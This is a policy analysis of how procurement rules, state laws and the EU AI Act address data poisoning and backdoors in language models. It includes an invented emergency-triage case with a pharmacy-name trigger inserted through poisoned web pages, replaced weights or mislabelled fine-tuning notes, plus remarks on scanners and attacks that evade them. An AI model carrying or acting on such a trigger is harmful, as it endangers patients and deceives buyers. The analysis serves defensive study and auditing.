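The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets AI purchasing policy for civilian agencies, and much of the recent policy concerns model outputs. A 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". It also directs the budget office to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose model weights. An agency that follows this approach will have trouble using a scanner like Microsoft's,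 which needs the weights. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance on the same two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The most detailed civilian rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before completing a formal rulemaking. The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data.

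A GSA testing provision, quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), allows the government to run "automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. The list does not name poisoning or backdoors, but "other factors" is broad enough to include a search for triggers.

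A bias test could find some backdoors by accident. If an attacker had trained a model to praise one politician whenever a prompt named that politician, a tester who tried the names of a thousand politicians would probably notice. The same test would miss the backdoor in the sleeper-agent models, whose trigger was the year 2024. A right to run automated assessments also does not clearly include a right to inspect the weights.

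The clause relies heavily on paperwork for everything that goes into the finished product. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors. Contractors show compliance through subcontractors' attestations, records of the vetting and the contract terms they pass on to subcontractors. They must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

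The definition of a subcontractor leaves an important gap because it covers only companies that process, transmit or handle government data. If a contractor licenses a model from a small laboratory and runs it on the contractor's own servers, the laboratory never touches government data. It therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although it trained the model and is one of the parties best placed to plant a backdoor. Nvidia had lobbied for this approach over the summer, arguing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The approach is reasonable for a clause meant to keep government data from leaking, but it is a poor fit for poisoning, where the main concern is who made the model.

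The contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less accurate or more biased. An update that introduced a backdoor might qualify if the contractor knew about it. A backdoor that was in the model from the start and is discovered later is harder to describe as a change.

### Excluding models by origin

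Since testing can't show that a model is free of backdoors and poisoned data, a buyer can refuse models from suppliers it distrusts. The law firm Freshfields compares the new US AI bans to an earlier ban in section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, which covered telecommunications equipment associated with the Chinese company Huawei.

Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove all AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the firm behind it. The ban also covers successor models and AI from companies that High Flyer funds or supports, or in which it owns at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use any of this AI to perform a defense contract. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604* bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

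Under section 1532, the department only had to consider issuing guidance against AI from other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under those countries' influence. Contractors must avoid such a company's AI only if the department has issued guidance that covers it, so the section alone doesn't ban a model from Alibaba, for example. Some summaries, including those by the Congressional Research Service and WilmerHale, describe the section more broadly, as a general ban on AI from the four countries.

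GSA loosened its proposed restrictions on foreign models when it revised its clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft banned foreign AI outright, including open-source components. Under the June draft, contractors were to "maximize" their use of models under US control. Holland & Knight (2026) lists the draft's criteria, which included a US developer and protection against foreign governments that might compel disclosure of government data. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the move towards risk-based screening but called the obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable.

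The final clause still has rules on origin and foreign control, but contractors don't have to pass them on for a "fully open" model. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights, architecture, code and all the training and testing data, so one with published weights but secret data isn't exempt. This is one of the few rules in these documents that depend on how much of a model outsiders can inspect. If somebody identified a poisoned page, anyone could check whether a fully open model had been trained on it, though openness doesn't prove that a model is free of poisoned data or backdoors.

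#### The case for exclusion

The best argument for exclusion is that a clean test result is worth much less when the supplier may be hostile. Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of the backdoored models that repeated a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on clean models. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a supplier has planted a backdoor, and the scanner finds nothing. If the 88% figure applied to this supplier, the chance of a backdoor would fall to about 3%:

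(0.20 × 0.12) / (0.20 × 0.12 + 0.80) ≈ 0.03

But a well-funded supplier could read about the scanner and build a backdoor that it misses. If the scanner had no chance of catching that backdoor, a clean result would leave the buyer's estimate at 20%. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues require control of the training, which a hostile supplier has. A buyer facing such a supplier can do little except buy from someone else or limit what the model can access.

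Exclusion is also fairly easy to enforce. A contractor's purchase records and software inventory will usually show whether it uses DeepSeek, and an official can check them without knowing anything about machine learning. The check is harder when the contractor uses a model through another company's interface, because that company could switch models without telling anyone.

#### What exclusion misses

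Banning AI models by their developer's country of origin leaves much of the danger in place. American developers also train on web pages that anyone can edit or buy, and a ban on Chinese models would not stop an attacker from poisoning those pages. Nor would it stop a dishonest employee at an American company, or a stranger who tampers with an American model and uploads the altered copy to a public hub.

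Derived models are harder to classify. An American company might download a DeepSeek model, fine-tune it on customer-service conversations and sell it under a new name. Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and its "successor" AI, and a contractor could argue that the new model is neither. Yet any backdoors in the original might survive the fine-tuning. The lineage entry in the G7's bill of materials would show that the new model is based on DeepSeek's, but the bill of materials is voluntary.

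Excluding some models also provides no information about those that remain. A buyer that removes DeepSeek from its systems learns nothing about whether its American model has a backdoor, and may feel less need to check.

The ban also does not rest on a public finding that DeepSeek's models contain backdoors. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of several of the models in September 2025. Its security tests measured how easily attackers could hijack agents built on the models, and how often the models obeyed harmful requests after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. Any model might have these weaknesses, and neither test searched for a planted trigger. Government testers could look for one, because Section 1532 lets the department waive its ban for research and evaluation.

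Excluding a supplier therefore makes most sense as a judgement about its motives. Buyers still need to inspect the models they accept, because most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated don't require the developer's cooperation.

### State laws for frontier developers

The purchasing rules protect the government as a customer, while some states have passed laws that apply to developers of the most capable models, whoever buys them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year.

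These companies must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This requirement clearly covers an employee who secretly edits the weights, whereas the EU AI Act's wording on "third parties" leaves that case in doubt. It does not cover weights that the developer has already released, so it does not protect a company that downloads an altered copy.

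California's law does not specifically address poisoned training data. The better argument is that poisoning is an unauthorised modification of the weights, because the attacker who caused the change had no permission. A developer could argue that it is not, because the developer ran the training and authorised every change to the weights. But the law's duty covers weights that already exist, and reading it as a duty to screen web pages before training would be a stretch. A backdoor that the company's management chose to plant would be authorised under either argument.

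The law's reporting duty is narrower still. Developers must report unauthorised access or changes to a model's weights that result in death or bodily injury. If someone altered a coding agent so that it copied customers' files to an outside server, the developer would have to report it only if the incident fell into another category, such as harm from what the law defines as a catastrophic risk.

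Developers may remove details from their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security. Readers can learn whether a company claims to control access to its weights, but not whether the controls work. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about whether a company follows its own framework. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and these employees are among the few people who could know that such a statement was false.

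New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers, but these laws do not apply yet. They also address tampering with model weights. In any state, a duty to protect weights covers a model only after training has produced it, so a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still release a model with a backdoor from a poisoned web page in its training data.

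## One supplied model taken through the requirements

This case is invented. A laboratory publishes the weights of a language model with 8 billion parameters under an open-source licence but keeps its training data private. A software vendor downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 40,000 notes that nurses wrote as patients arrived at emergency departments. Each note carries an urgency level, from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait). Partner hospitals supplied 30,000 notes, and a labelling firm supplied the other 10,000. The vendor sells the finished triage system to a public hospital, which sends it notes through an interface and never receives the weights.

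The system has a backdoor: if a note mentions Harrow Lane Pharmacy, it answers 5. A man with crushing chest pain would wait behind people with sprained ankles because a nurse wrote down where he collects his prescriptions. On all other notes the system is as accurate as a clean one. The backdoor could have got in at any of three points:

- Pre-training data: an outsider posted several hundred realistic case reports on web pages that the laboratory later collected, all treating the pharmacy's customers as non-urgent.
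- Released weights: an intruder took over the laboratory's account on a public model hub and replaced the weights with a backdoored copy.
- Fine-tuning data: a worker at the labelling firm added 60 notes that mention the pharmacy and labelled them all 5, whatever the symptoms.

Poisoning web pages is the least certain of these for the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call it a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or changes the model as intended. They also report a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. In the triage case, we assume the backdoor survived the vendor's fine-tuning.

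The EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Triage software may also count as a medical device, in which case a notified body would normally assess it. This example assumes that the sale takes place at the end of 2028, when the Act's high-risk rules apply both to listed uses and to medical devices, and that prEN 18282 has been published as drafted. For the US rules, it assumes instead that the buyer is either a military hospital or a veterans' hospital using a GSA contract.

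### Who holds the evidence

| Requirement | Evidence it calls for | Who holds it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10, 11 and 15 | Technical file on data, tests and security measures | Vendor | Authorities and any notified body, but not the hospital |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Written agreement on information and access | Laboratory | Vendor, if the laboratory signs |
| AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Public summary of training content | Laboratory | Anyone |
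| prEN 18282 (draft) | Poisoning tests, or a written reason for using other measures | Vendor | As for the technical file |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | File hashes, data sources, repeated evaluations | Laboratory and vendor | Hashes: anyone. The rest: by contract |
| NIST draft controls | Threat model, quality targets, monitoring records | Vendor and hospital | The hospital's assessor, with the vendor's part by contract |
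| Joint advisory | Signed data records, certificate on known compromised data | Laboratory, labelling firm and vendor | Certificate: the hospital, if it insists. Records: by contract |
| GSA clause | Subcontractors' attestations, results of government tests | Vendor and government | The agency |
| NDAA section 1513 | Not yet settled | – | – |
| NDAA section 1532 | Records of which company developed the model | Vendor | The Defense Department |

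The hospital has the most to lose but is entitled to very little of this information. Under the AI Act, it gets the instructions for use. If the vendor follows ETSI's standard and considers the base model poorly documented, hospital staff should also see the vendor's written reasons for using the model.

The pre-training records are the hardest to reach. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) traces what the developer of a general-purpose model has to pass on. The developer must publish a summary of its training content, but a summary would not identify a few hundred pages. The laboratory's open licence exempts it from giving the vendor more detail, and the two companies have never been in contact, so they have not negotiated the written agreement expected under Article 25(4). A notified body could inspect the vendor's 40,000 notes, but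 the vendor has no pre-training data to show it.

### Which backdoors it would have exposed

| Requirement | Poisoned web pages | Replaced weights | Poisoned notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10, 11 and 15 | Only if the vendor scanned the weights successfully | Only if the vendor scanned or checked the file | Probably, if someone rechecked the labels |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Unlikely, even with the laboratory's records | Yes, if the laboratory supplied a hash and the vendor used it | No |
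| AI Act, general-purpose model rules | No | No | No |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Only through a successful scan | Only through a successful scan | Possibly, and a test could reveal a weak filter |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, though page records would help later | Yes, if the vendor compared hashes | Possibly, through the required data checks |
| NIST draft controls | Only if the buyer's own targets include a search | Only if the buyer's own targets include a search | Only if the buyer's own targets include a search |
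| Joint advisory | No | No, because it covers only data | Possibly, and signed records would name the worker |
| GSA clause | Only if a government test included the pharmacy | Only if a government test included the pharmacy | Only if a government test included the pharmacy |
| NDAA section 1513 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| NDAA section 1532 | No | No | No |

Comparing hashes would expose the replaced weights if the laboratory had posted the hash on its own website, but not if the intruder had changed the weights inside the laboratory before anyone computed the hash. The hospital can't repeat the check on the vendor's weights, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore their hash, so it would need the vendor's record of the comparison.

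Banerjee and Aarne worry more about replaced weights than about cruder tampering, such as random changes to a model, because crude tampering makes the model suddenly worse than the copies its developer saved during training. They recommend that developers sign those copies and verify them at each stage, which would extend the protection back into the laboratory.

To find the poisoned web pages, even the laboratory would have to pick out several hundred plausible case reports from trillions of words. The other way to look for the backdoor is to scan the model's weights, but researchers have mostly tested scanners on models that recite a fixed sentence, whereas this backdoor changes a single digit in the output.

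The poisoned notes are much easier to find. The labelling firm supplied 10,000 notes, 60 of them poisoned. A nurse who rechecked a random 500 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.994^500) of seeing at least one poisoned note, and at a minute each the work would take about a day. Chest pain labelled "can wait" is plainly wrong, but the nurse might take it for an honest mistake, so the vendor should look for anything the wrongly labelled notes have in common.

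Research supports checking the data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that monitoring the fine-tuning data picked out poisoned examples, while audits that tested the model from outside mostly missed the planted behaviour. But a more skilled attacker could avoid wrong labels. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past a language model that had been given exact details of how the attack worked. They also cite backdoors that a model learns by generalising, where neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the data.

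The GSA clause does poorly against the three backdoors, each of which came in through either the laboratory or the labelling firm. Neither company handles government data, so the vendor would not need an attestation from either. Section 1532 would matter at a military hospital only if DeepSeek had developed the base model.

NIST's advice to treat a model as an untrusted component works better for triage than for ranking job applicants. Hospitals already measure pulse, blood pressure and oxygen levels. A simple rule could rule out level 5 for any patient whose readings fall outside set limits, whatever the model answers. This would block some of the harmful answers from all three backdoors, even if nobody had found any of them yet. It would not protect a patient with chest pain and normal readings.

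### Two attempts to turn the AI Act into checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's duties into 48 smaller requirements and matches them with 66 activities for an assessor. It labels 53 of these activities as controls, which concern procedures and documents, and 13 as tests, which measure how a system behaves.

For resistance to attacks, Buscemi and colleagues list one activity, red teaming, in which the assessor checks whether anyone has done adversarial testing. Data poisoning and backdoors are not named in any of the 66 activities. The triage vendor could spend a week typing confusing notes into its system and truthfully report that it had done red teaming. Buscemi and colleagues also apply their list to a program that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. The red teaming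 there simulated attacks on the finished program, not on its training data.

Their provenance controls would be more useful. An assessor checks that the provider logs every change to its data, tracks dataset versions and can trace a deployed model back to the raw data. These controls would not have stopped the worker at the labelling firm, but they would help an investigator find the worker's notes.

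Punzi and colleagues go into more detail on poisoning. Working with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they wrote 488 questions for companies that build CV-screening systems on someone else's model. In the 21 questions that concern Article 15(5), they ask how the company spots signs of poisoning, checks the integrity of pre-trained components, and authenticates and logs model updates to "prevent silent insertion of malicious weights". They also ask whether it collects logs and data securely enough to analyse a poisoning incident afterwards. For systems that keep learning after release, they ask about tampering by authorised staff, whom Article 15(5) may not cover.

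The question about pre-trained components could have exposed the replaced weights, since an honest vendor that had never compared the hashes would have to say so. But the questions are open-ended, so a vendor could answer the one about poisoning with "we run anomaly detection" without having to say what share of planted poison its methods catch or which backdoors they would miss. The questions are also written for a company that does no fine-tuning, so those on data governance concern test data. The triage vendor would have to adapt them to cover the labelling firm's notes.

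Asking better questions can't make up for information that a developer doesn't share. Punzi and colleagues think the voluntary code of practice largely preserves the gap between what model developers tell regulators and what they tell companies that build on their models. They also think written agreements could narrow this gap. The AI Office has not yet published its recommended terms for such agreements.

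### The dispute over process requirements

The vendor could follow most of these rules faithfully and still deliver the backdoor. Critics of process requirements regard this as a basic defect. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an economic analysis of AI regulation, distinguishes how auditable a provider makes itself from how well others can check it independently. It concludes that extra documents need not amount to independent verification if the provider controls the process that produces them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues fear that even outside audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

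A related criticism applies even when the checking is independent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which considers how states could check one another's compliance with rules on large AI models, notes that proving a developer followed a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. For example, an auditor could confirm that the vendor ran its filter on all 40,000 notes without learning whether the filter catches poisoned ones.

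Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, defends process requirements. In a talk at CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, McGraw described how software security had changed over 30 years. Specialists first attacked finished programs from outside, then analysed their code and design, and eventually adopted process-driven standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model. McGraw argues that no "security meter" exists for AI, so developers should meanwhile clean up their training data and apply good assurance processes. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which McGraw co-founded, published a paper making this case in May 2026, and Schneier (2026) reproduced part of the argument in *On AI Security*.

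The legal scholar Fabian Teichmann provides some support for this view in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. He reads the Act as requiring providers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, not to zero. On that reading, a backdoor in a compliant system would not prove that the law had failed.

The comparison with software is helpful but incomplete. Most software flaws are accidents, which careful work makes rarer, but an attacker who plants a backdoor can study the vendor's process and choose a route it doesn't cover. Software companies can also learn from bug reports which practices work, while nobody has a comparable count of backdoors in commercial models. An engineer who suspects a program can read its code, but can't read a model's weights in the same way.

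Still, the triage case supports much of what the defenders say about records. A worker whose name is attached to every note has a reason not to tamper with them that an anonymous author of web pages lacks. Comparing hashes completely blocks one route of attack. Records help most after an incident, for example if a nurse notices that three patients who use Harrow Lane Pharmacy have waited far too long.

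1. The vendor searches its 40,000 notes for the pharmacy's name. If it finds 60 notes from one worker, all labelled 5, it removes them, retrains from the base model and checks whether the backdoor has gone.
2. If it finds nothing suspicious, it compares its copy of the base model with the laboratory's hash. A mismatch would point to the replaced weights.
3. If the hashes match, suspicion falls on the laboratory. Its staff can search the collected web pages for the pharmacy and warn everyone else who uses the model.

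Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every change to training data so that developers can investigate in this way. They think finding the examples behind a known bad behaviour is easier than filtering out unknown poison, though they list both as open problems. Without these records, the vendor could withdraw the triage system but would not know whether its next product, built from the same parts, had the same backdoor.

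Legislators and buyers therefore have good reason to require records, but the records don't justify a vendor telling a hospital that its system has no backdoor. The critics' objection is strongest when a rule only requires a process to exist, and much weaker if the rule also requires someone independent to measure how well the process works.

### Wording that an assessor could check

A contract for the triage system could include clauses like these:

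- The vendor gives an auditor chosen by the hospital the original base weights, the fine-tuned weights and the exact version in use, with a hash of each.
- The vendor records who supplied and labelled each note, and when. The auditor may inspect the notes and records at the vendor's offices within ten working days of asking.
- The test report describes the assumed attacker, including what that attacker could tamper with and how much of it. It also lists the kinds of backdoor that the tests could not have found.
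- An independent tester plants poisoned notes in a copy of the data without revealing what they look like. The vendor filters the data and retrains as usual. The report gives the number of notes planted, the share the filter removed, the share of clean notes removed by mistake and how often the trigger still works.
- The urgency level must not change when only the patient's name, address or pharmacy changes.

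The clauses on access resemble what Brundage and colleagues want for audits of leading developers, where auditors would see model internals and training processes and interview staff. Auditors could examine the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They should also choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and their conclusions should lapse when a change to the system undermines them. Brundage and colleagues want especially strong audit requirements when governments buy AI for health and defence. A small vendor would need a cheaper version, but inspecting 40,000 notes is a modest job compared with auditing a leading laboratory.

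Because vendors would have to state which attacker they tested against, the hospital could compare their test reports. If a vendor considered only outside attackers, the hospital would know that nobody had tested for a dishonest worker at the labelling firm. The hospital could also see whether a second vendor's lower detection rate came from a weaker filter or a harder test.

The tester can use the measured detection rate to estimate how many notes an attacker would have to submit. If the tester plants 100 notes and the filter removes 93, an attacker who needs 60 notes to get through would have to submit about 860, nearly a tenth of the labelling firm's contribution. Simply counting pharmacy names would probably reveal that many. With only 100 planted notes, however, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 86% and 97%.

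The same figure is less reassuring for web data. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would need to poison only about 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token dataset to get 250 documents through. It therefore makes sense to demand measured rates for fine-tuning data first, because attackers have less data to hide poison in and it is more practical for the vendor to retrain several times.

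The vendor should not run the test, because it could choose poison that its own filter catches. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which specialist security firms try to poison models at leading developers. The firms would attack copies of the training systems to avoid ruining a real training run. Participation would be voluntary at first and could become mandatory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified, so a hospital would at best learn the general lessons.

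The clause on irrelevant details turns the broad demand for resilience into a requirement the hospital can test through its interface. It could take 20 notes about seriously ill patients, insert the names of 1,000 pharmacies one at a time and look for changes in the urgency level. Those 20,000 queries would expose the Harrow Lane backdoor however it was introduced. The clause covers only the listed kinds of trigger, so an attacker who had read the contract would choose another kind, such as an unusual abbreviation. But a single failure would prove a breach of the clause, without either side having to argue about what level of security was "appropriate".

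None of these clauses gives the hospital the laboratory's pre-training records. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends a bill of materials for every AI model a company uses, including its training data sources. Punzi and colleagues point to template contract clauses that a group of public buyers drafted with the European Commission's support. The hospital could start from those templates and require the vendor to obtain matching terms from its suppliers, but the laboratory would have little reason to accept terms from a vendor that pays it nothing.

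The hospital would also have to trust that the records describe the model it bought. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem when a system contains other companies' models and datasets, some of them available only through an interface. It calls for more work on remote attestation, which would let someone check claims about those components from a distance. Baker and colleagues discuss re-running parts of training to check that a model came from the declared data and code, but say the technical methods need substantial research. They consider staff interviews and whistleblower protection closer to ready.

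Even a perfect check of this kind would prove only that the model came from the declared data, which could include the poisoned case reports. Until such methods exist, the vendor's best option is to choose a base model whose developer publishes its training data or lets an auditor inspect it.
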